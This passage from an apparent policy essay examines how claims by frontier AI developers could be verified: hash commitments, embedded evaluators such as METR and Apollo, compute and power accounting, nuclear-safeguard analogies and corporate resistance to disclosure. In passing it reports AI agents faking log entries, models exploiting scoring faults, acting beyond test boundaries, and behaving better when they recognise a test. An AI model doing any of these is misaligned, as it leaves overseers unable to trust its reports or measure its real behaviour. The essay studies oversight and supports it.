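| Developer B | −7 | 20 | −4 | 9 |
| Developer C | 5 | −11 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum that each announces | 29 | −3 | −11 | Total: 15 |

Each developer adds up the column of numbers it holds and announces the sum. Together, the three sums make 15, the correct total, although nobody has seen anyone else's count. Real systems draw the random numbers from a far larger range, so a single number reveals nothing about a developer's count.

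The method protects confidentiality less well when there are few participants. If A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total of 15 and find that C had 2 near misses. The method also doesn't stop C from falsely entering 0.

Repeated questions can also reveal a secret. Someone allowed to ask only whether a training run exceeded a given size can keep asking about different sizes, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to narrow the true figure to about a thousandth of the original range. A platform therefore has to limit how many questions people can ask, as well as how many people can read the reports.

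When an outside evaluator tests a model, the developer wants to protect its weights and the evaluator its questions. A developer that has seen the questions could train the model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot designed to keep the questions secret. Company staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. In principle, a government could test a foreign company's model this way without revealing a classified benchmark. Both sides would have to trust the hardware and software that protect the weights and the questions. The evaluator would also need evidence that it was testing the model the developer planned to use.

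### Sealing a record with a hash

A hash function can provide some of that evidence. It turns any file, from a short note to a full set of model weights, into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

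A developer can therefore lodge the hash of a record with a platform and keep the record itself secret. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on 50 hacking tasks, and the model completes 17:

1. The developer writes a record of the date, the model, the test conditions and the score, and adds a long random number called a salt.
2. It puts the record and the salt through the hash function.
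3. It sends the hash to the platform, whose staff note when it arrived. They cannot read the score.
4. A year later the model breaks into a hospital's network, and investigators ask for the record. The developer hands over the record and the salt.
5. The investigators put both through the same function and compare the result with the hash on file. If the developer has changed 17 to 12, the two will not match.

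The score is a whole number from 0 to 50, so without the salt, a rival who knew the rest of the wording could hash all 51 versions and see which one matched.

A match shows that the developer has not altered the record since lodging the hash, but not that the record was true or complete. The hash will still match if staff wrote down a false score of 12 on the day of the test, or if the developer ran the test five times and recorded only the lowest score. A dishonest developer could also lodge two records with different scores and later reveal the more convenient one. The platform can prevent this by issuing one numbered slot for each test and requiring the developer to open every slot. If the developer refuses to hand over a record or claims to have lost it, investigators cannot work out what it contained from the 64-character hash.

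In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents faked some of the entries in its logs. If OpenAI had lodged a hash of the logs every hour, anyone who rewrote them later would have been caught, but the hashes would not have revealed that some entries were false from the start.

Commitments also help to identify a model. An evaluator can hash the weights it tested, and an inspector can later hash the weights on the company's servers. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. But any further training changes the hash, so an inspector can't tell from a mismatch whether the model has become more dangerous or the developer only fixed a small fault.

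### Checking documents and testing models

Checking whether a record is true requires examining its reasoning or comparing it with evidence from another source. A document check is the cheapest way to start. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's role in AI research. METR also had access to some non-public material, and it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

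The company had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the questions' framing and lack of detail. These objections would stand even if every figure in the report were correct. A careful reader with no power to inspect the company can thus find a weak argument, but is unlikely to discover a test that the company left out.

An independent evaluator can also run its own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims and guard against blind spots. In early 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access, letting it test internal models and read their chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a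 private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. A platform could use the same arrangement and send the private reports to its cleared staff.

Outside testing also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do. A platform that commissions tests would therefore need to set security rules for evaluators and require them to report incidents, just as developers do.

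### Evaluators inside the company

An ordinary test lasts a few weeks and covers only what the evaluator thought to ask. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Altman said that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

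Anthropic did much of this within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explained that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work with other companies. For the same reason, the six do not share their work with METR colleagues, including those on other Anthropic projects.

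METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the redaction covers.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Yet Anthropic says that evaluating frontier models properly requires expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms do not give it that freedom to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider widening them.

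An evaluator's independence is also in question when it depends on the company for business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should be an embedded evaluator at a company with which they have other significant business. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

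On 5 November METR published the most revealing result of deep access so far, from an assessment that was separate from the embedded team and began before it arrived. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

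METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, so the public received little of the evidence. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence they could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining how Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up would give competitors a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

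His argument is reasonable, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two or three cleared staff from an international platform could read the complete report and, without publishing any secrets, say whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI moved later and more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examined in detail:

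- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
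- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

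All these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can choose not to renew them. In November, Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should cover embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing. Illinois has already legislated on auditing. From January 2028, according to MINT Research, SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A platform could collect those summaries as soon as they are published, but would need permission to see the full audits.

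### Counting chips and electricity

Embedded evaluators see only what the company lets them see. But a large training run leaves traces outside the developer's control, because others make the chips, supply the electricity and often own the data centre.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that auditors of the largest data centres should receive detailed, anonymised reports of how operators use their chips. He also describes a proposal for spot checks in which the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The check shows the auditor whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

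Reports from computing providers would be more useful if countries shared them. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford pointed out that a developer could avoid scrutiny by splitting a training run between providers in different countries (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024). To protect customers' secrets, he suggested that providers report only metadata where possible, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. Providers could adapt the methods they already have for detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Trager accepted that governments might need exceptions for national security, which would leave gaps in the records. Some frontier developers own their data centres, so the provider's reports on them would not be independent.

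An inspector can check a declared training run with simple arithmetic. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so they achieve about 40 per cent of that speed. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

This is about 31 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and three times California's. At the same rate, the run would pass the EU's threshold in less than three days and California's after 29 days.

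Now suppose the developer declares only 1 × 10^26 operations. The chips would then have averaged about 13 per cent of their top speed over the full 90 days, which is low for a well-run training cluster. The developer explains that it trained the model for 29 days and then left the chips idle.

The inspector can test this explanation against the electricity meter. Nvidia's H100, a chip of roughly this speed, draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling double that figure, the site needs 140 megawatts at full load, or about 300 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. Idle servers still use some power, so a month of training followed by two idle months might use about half as much. A reading close to 300 gigawatt-hours would be inconsistent with the developer's explanation.

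It would not prove that the developer lied about the model, because the chips might have spent the other 61 days serving customers or running failed experiments. The inspector would next ask for the scheduling records and compare them with bills or network traffic from those dates.

The calculation is also imprecise. If the chips achieve between 30 and 50 per cent of their top speed, the total lies between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26. Many chips also work about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, so the inspector has to know which format the developer used. The inspector can detect a declaration that is wrong by a factor of three, but not one that is wrong by 10 per cent. If the developer had spread the run equally over four countries, each country would have hosted fewer than 8 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold, and only someone with all four reports could have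 calculated the total.

Some researchers would use the same records to enforce a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

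Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, state intelligence and inspections at short notice. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that the checks could leak sensitive information. A transparency platform has a more modest aim and could start with records of the largest sites. This would miss small, hidden clusters, but a developer would struggle to train a frontier model on one of those.

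### Employees and inspectors

Whistleblowers are especially useful for checking whether a report is complete. An employee might know that a manager told staff to leave out a bad test result, which electricity records cannot show. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews to detect banned research that needs few chips.

Employees will speak only if they think it is safe. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from public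 information, but the fear alone could make evaluators less effective.

Clear written permission would help. Anthropic allows its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on excluded subjects. CNA reported that METR wants all developers to permit private interviews. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company about a serious danger. An engineer who wrote to an international secretariat might have no protection, so states would probably have to add the secretariat to the list of protected recipients.

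Inspectors can check some of what they learn from employees and documents. In Belfield's plan, they would visit data centres, look for tampering with the chips and check whether the site matched its usage reports. They could count the racks, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales list and read the electricity meter. They could also ask an operator to show which jobs ran on a date the inspectors chose, which is harder to prepare for than a general tour.

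### True numbers that mislead

Even a platform that confirms every figure can mislead its readers. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had greatly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

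The public statement was consistent with these figures, but a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A platform could reduce this problem by requiring a central estimate and a range instead of a phrase.

A test score can also depend on a choice that readers do not see. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not consider them robust.

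The same test can produce several honest figures. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 properly, fails 30 and gets full marks on the other 20 by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Its success rate is 50 per cent if the evaluator counts the 20 as failures, 70 per cent if it counts them as successes and 62.5 per cent if it leaves them out. A government that received a figure of 50 per cent from one developer and 70 per cent from another might think the second model was far more capable, even if the two had behaved identically. The evaluator should therefore report both the score and how often the model cheated.

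A model that recognises a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so the results may make it look safer than it is, and no choice of scoring can correct for this. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of noticing something artificial in about 13 per cent of automated test scenarios, according to the Greek magazine LiFO. In one conversation the model told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it.

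The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the conversations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 13 per cent of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8.7 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, they will measure 1 per cent, and a report of that result would describe the tests accurately but understate the rate in real use tenfold.

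METR had a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. Studying records of ordinary work is a partial remedy, because such work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo will try this at OpenAI, where the claims it will assess include one that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. These records are among the most sensitive a developer holds, so only people with deep access can do this check.

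### What nuclear safeguards can teach

The IAEA has checked confidential declarations for decades under safeguards agreements. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Plant operators keep accounts of the material. Inspectors then visit to count containers, weigh and measure the material, and take samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals.

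The basic calculation resembles the one for chips. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. It should have 105 kilograms left, but the inspectors measure 104. The missing kilogram could be a measurement error or residue in the pipes, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, so one missing kilogram is not an emergency by itself, but a similar shortfall every year would be much more worrying.

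IAEA safeguards also protect commercial secrets. The standard agreement requires the IAEA to guard any confidential information that its inspectors learn, and a state can reject individual inspectors. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol with wider inspection rights. It allows "managed access", in which the operator may cover sensitive equipment or restrict the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA keeps detailed data confidential and publishes general conclusions about each state.

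Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. The material Iraq had declared was largely in order, but its declaration was incomplete. Partly in response, the IAEA's members adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit some undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

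In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had found evidence that North Korea's report was false, but they could not force the government to correct it.

Much of this method would work for data centres. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and put seals and cameras on server racks. Managed access could keep them away from screens that show customers' data. Tracking new chips might even be easier than tracking nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that many steps of the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of export-controlled dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The Iraqi case suggests that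 inspectors would also need a right to visit undeclared sites.

The method works much less well for the models themselves. Removing plutonium from a plant leaves a gap in the accounts, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the accounts would still balance. There is also no equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs changes little over time, while the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, which is why they set their limits low.

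Commercial secrets are also harder to protect in AI evaluations than in nuclear inspections. A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without learning much about how the plant makes money. At Anthropic, the evidence most useful to METR for judging the speed of AI research was mostly information that the company did not want its competitors to see. A screen or a locked door cannot hide such secrets without also hiding the evidence, so evaluators have to see them, and their contracts have to specify what they may tell others.

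## Which disclosures companies would resist

The limits Anthropic and OpenAI place on their embedded evaluators are better evidence of what the two companies guard than their statements in favour of openness are. The table ranks nine kinds of disclosure from least to most guarded, based mainly on how wide an audience developers have accepted so far.

| Rank | Disclosure | What companies have done |
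|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse by outsiders | OpenAI published eight reports between February 2024 and October 2025 |
| 2 | Incidents caused by their own models | OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted break-ins, sometimes months after they happened |
| 3 | Capabilities of unreleased models | Companies describe them in general terms and let chosen evaluators test them |
| 4 | Computing power | Anthropic told investors its total spending; most developers withhold the figure for each model |
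| 5 | Security weaknesses | Six rivals exchange them privately |
| 6 | Internal deployment | Large developers send California confidential summaries because the law requires it |
| 7 | Training data | xAI sued to avoid publishing a summary |
| 8 | How far AI has automated research | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| 9 | Training methods | Anthropic withholds model architecture even from evaluators in its offices |

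Companies are most willing to disclose how other people misuse their products. The OpenAI reports listed by the Future of Life Institute, for example, describe the accounts the company closed and tactics such as phishing and influence campaigns. Such reports are good publicity because they show the company catching misuse by others.

Hints about unreleased models can be good publicity. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman asked people to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had much more capable models. Publishing test results would let people check that claim, but would also show rivals how far ahead the company was.

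OpenAI published how much computing power it used to train GPT-3 in 2020. In its GPT-4 report three years later, it withheld the hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Investors have since obtained some of the kinds of information that researchers were denied. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. These totals do not show how much went into any one model.

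The ranking relies heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, because they have let outsiders see the most. Meta or a Chinese developer might order the list differently. But xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and refused those on model documentation and copyright, which fits the ranking fairly well.

### Trade secrets

A developer may run hundreds of failed experiments before it finds a training method that works. A rival that learns the method can skip those failures, and the developer cannot take the information back. Patents offer little protection because outsiders cannot see which method a rival used.

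Competitors can already copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how they were developed, by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year. The estimate comes from an anonymous source, and the companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

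Several disputes over disclosure have involved trade secrets. Google signed the EU Code in 2025 but warned that requirements to expose trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. In December 2025 xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

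Elon Musk's social media company, X, had more success challenging an earlier California law. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the state probably could not make X report how it defined subjects such as hate speech, because that would force the company to express opinions on controversial matters. A duty to report facts, such as the number of operations in a training run, is therefore easier to defend in an American court than a duty to say how dangerous a model is.

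The trade-secret argument is strong for training methods and the exact mix of training data. It is much weaker for a model's total computing power, because a rival would learn little from it about how to build the model. It is weaker still for the fact that a safety test took place.

Delaying publication would answer part of the objection. Share offerings already work this way. Anthropic first submitted its draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confidentially, and investors saw the document later. A platform could receive a report at once and publish it after a year. But the public would then learn about a model's dangers too late to object to its release, when many people had already moved on to its successor. A delay of a few months might be enough to protect information about computing power, but a training method could stay valuable for years.

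Aggregation protects secrets sooner but hides differences between companies. If six developers report 30 near misses between them, each may have had five, or one may have had 25. Readers could follow the industry trend but would not know which company was worst and should be avoided. For safety failures, that seems to hide too much unless a regulator can also see each company's figures.

### Help for attackers

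A good explanation of how an AI agent escaped its test environment may also teach someone how to cause another escape. Similarly, explaining a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, may teach someone how to repeat it. Companies have good reason to keep such details private until they have fixed the problem.

Security researchers already have a workable compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The drawback is that customers unknowingly use a vulnerable product during that time. AI is harder to handle this way because some weaknesses have no complete fix, and a developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In these cases, a platform could publish that a weakness exists and how serious it is, but wait longer before revealing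 how to exploit it.

A company could also label an embarrassing report as dangerous, so someone else should decide whether to delay its disclosure. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They can delay for reasons of national security or public safety only if the US attorney general agrees. A platform could give this decision to its security-cleared staff and publish how often they allowed a delay.

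### Lawsuits, investors and political reprisals

Suppose an engineer writes in an incident report that the team saw the same behaviour in May and decided the existing monitoring was good enough. Other developers could learn a lot from that sentence, but in court it might sound like an admission of negligence. Hoefer points out that a candid report is just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor who wants to establish what a company knew and when.

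In its S-1, Anthropic says it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals' incidents reported while keeping its own quiet.

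Selling shares to the public increases a company's legal exposure. Investors can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. If a developer tells an international secretariat that it doubts a safeguard but sounds confident in its prospectus, a shareholder's lawyer will want the confidential report. Securities law also forces companies to disclose more, but they mostly respond with warnings about what "could" happen. These warnings protect the company against claims that it hid a risk, but readers learn little from them about which safeguards have failed.

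A frank company may also worry about how its own government will react. The Greek site Newsbeast, citing Politico in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, reported that Anthropic lists investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in public contracts among the possible consequences of its public positions on AI safety. This worry has some basis, since in June 2026 a reported weakness in Anthropic's safeguards led to the order that took two models offline, although Anthropic thought the concern did not justify the order.

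One remedy is to limit how courts can use a report. American law bars the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board from lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still collect the underlying facts themselves. If a similar rule covered incident reports to a platform, a hospital whose records an AI agent had deleted could still demand the agent's logs and question the engineers. But it could not use the report, the clearest account of what went wrong, as evidence. A patient suing with little money might lose the case under the same rule. The rule should not cover false reports or criminal cases. It would also need support in many countries, because a US law cannot stop an Australian court from admitting a report.

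Protection from regulatory penalties for companies that report early would harm victims less than protection from lawsuits, because victims could still sue. But a careless developer could escape a fine just by being the first to report its mistake. Governments could limit this by offering protection only for prompt, complete reports and withdrawing it when a company repeats a mistake.

### Competition law and the Frontier Model Forum

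Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information with each other. If two developers exchange their plans for training runs, they can also quietly agree to delay a release or keep prices high. American companies that collude can face private lawsuits for three times the damage they cause, and a supportive statement from a government agency does not prevent those lawsuits.

The Frontier Model Forum is the best example of what rivals will share despite this. The industry body has six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2023 it received its mandate to set up information-sharing, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members had signed a voluntary agreement by March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope with their experts and lawyers.

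The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists the nine purposes for which members can use what they learn from one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. All nine relate to safety or security. A member could use a rival's warning to improve its own defences, for example, but not to make its product more attractive to customers.

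The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum gave no figures and described no individual case in either publication, so outsiders can't tell whether members warned each other about escaping agents before the summer of 2026. It is still exploring how to share information with governments and plans to pilot sharing with other frontier companies. A second industry group, which includes Nvidia, announced its own exchange in August. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) described plans for confidential reports that would include near misses.

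OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect distillation of their models. Distillation harms all three, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate, but Hindustan Times reported that they limited what they shared because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety, but in Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies could do so without one. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt the sharing of threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

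Many officials are sceptical of the antitrust waiver that AI companies have requested. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawmakers and some smaller companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

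The sceptics have the better case on technical warnings. The two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems, as long as companies left out prices, costs and business plans. Agreements to slow development are riskier, because a court could see them as rivals restricting output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, found that existing exemptions only partly protect such agreements.

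A transparency platform doesn't require an agreement to slow AI development. Companies would report to a secretariat, which would decide what to pass on. It could warn every developer about a software flaw without much legal risk, but it should not send one developer's training schedule to another.

Statistics need more care. For years, US antitrust agencies generally accepted industry surveys if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, partly because they no longer thought it protected competition well enough. Even under the old guidance, a total for frontier computing power could fail if one developer had 30 per cent of it.

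A broad antitrust waiver could lead to higher prices and fewer new competitors if companies used safety meetings to manage the market. A waiver limited to technical threats would be less risky, especially if officials attended the meetings and the waiver expired after a few years.

### The cost for small companies

Large developers already employ lawyers and safety teams who could complete a report, but a company with 20 staff might have to take its best engineer off the product to do it.

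How much the cost of reporting matters depends on the compute threshold at which the duty to report starts. Suppose a chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A report that cost $1 million to prepare would add less than 1 per cent. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the run would cost about $14 million and the same report would add 7 per cent, a noticeable expense for a small developer.

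Some very small firms can evidently afford to complete questionnaires. Bogen and colleagues found that three of the first 24 organisations to file with the OECD had fewer than ten employees. An independent audit would cost much more.

Exempting small companies would help them but leave the public less protected. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, for example, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing escapes the heaviest duties. A better approach might be to require a short form from every developer above a computing threshold and audit only those whose models show dangerous capabilities.

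### How companies have shaped disclosure laws

Companies have supported some disclosure laws, mainly when the laws required things they already did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced duplicate paperwork, but it could have left California depending on documents it had no right to see.

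An early draft of SB 53 included yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill, so the final law relies mostly on what companies report about themselves.

The fight over New York's RAISE Act was more openly political. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

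In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the federal government give companies relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with it. A single national rule would suit any company that operates in all 50 states. But if that rule is voluntary, the public loses a legal right to some information and gets only what the company agrees to provide.

### What Altman and Amodei asked for

Altman called for an international forum in June, telling G7 leaders that it should set accepted standards for testing and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. On 23 September, he and Amodei took their proposals to the UN Security Council.

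According to Xinhua, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed verification and notification of incidents that matter for global security, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

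These proposals would require disclosures from the top half of the table. Common tests would reveal capabilities, and notification would reveal incidents. In Xinhua's account, neither man proposed disclosing training data or methods. Amodei's threshold for incidents, significance for global security, is also high, and the 20 visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not have met it.

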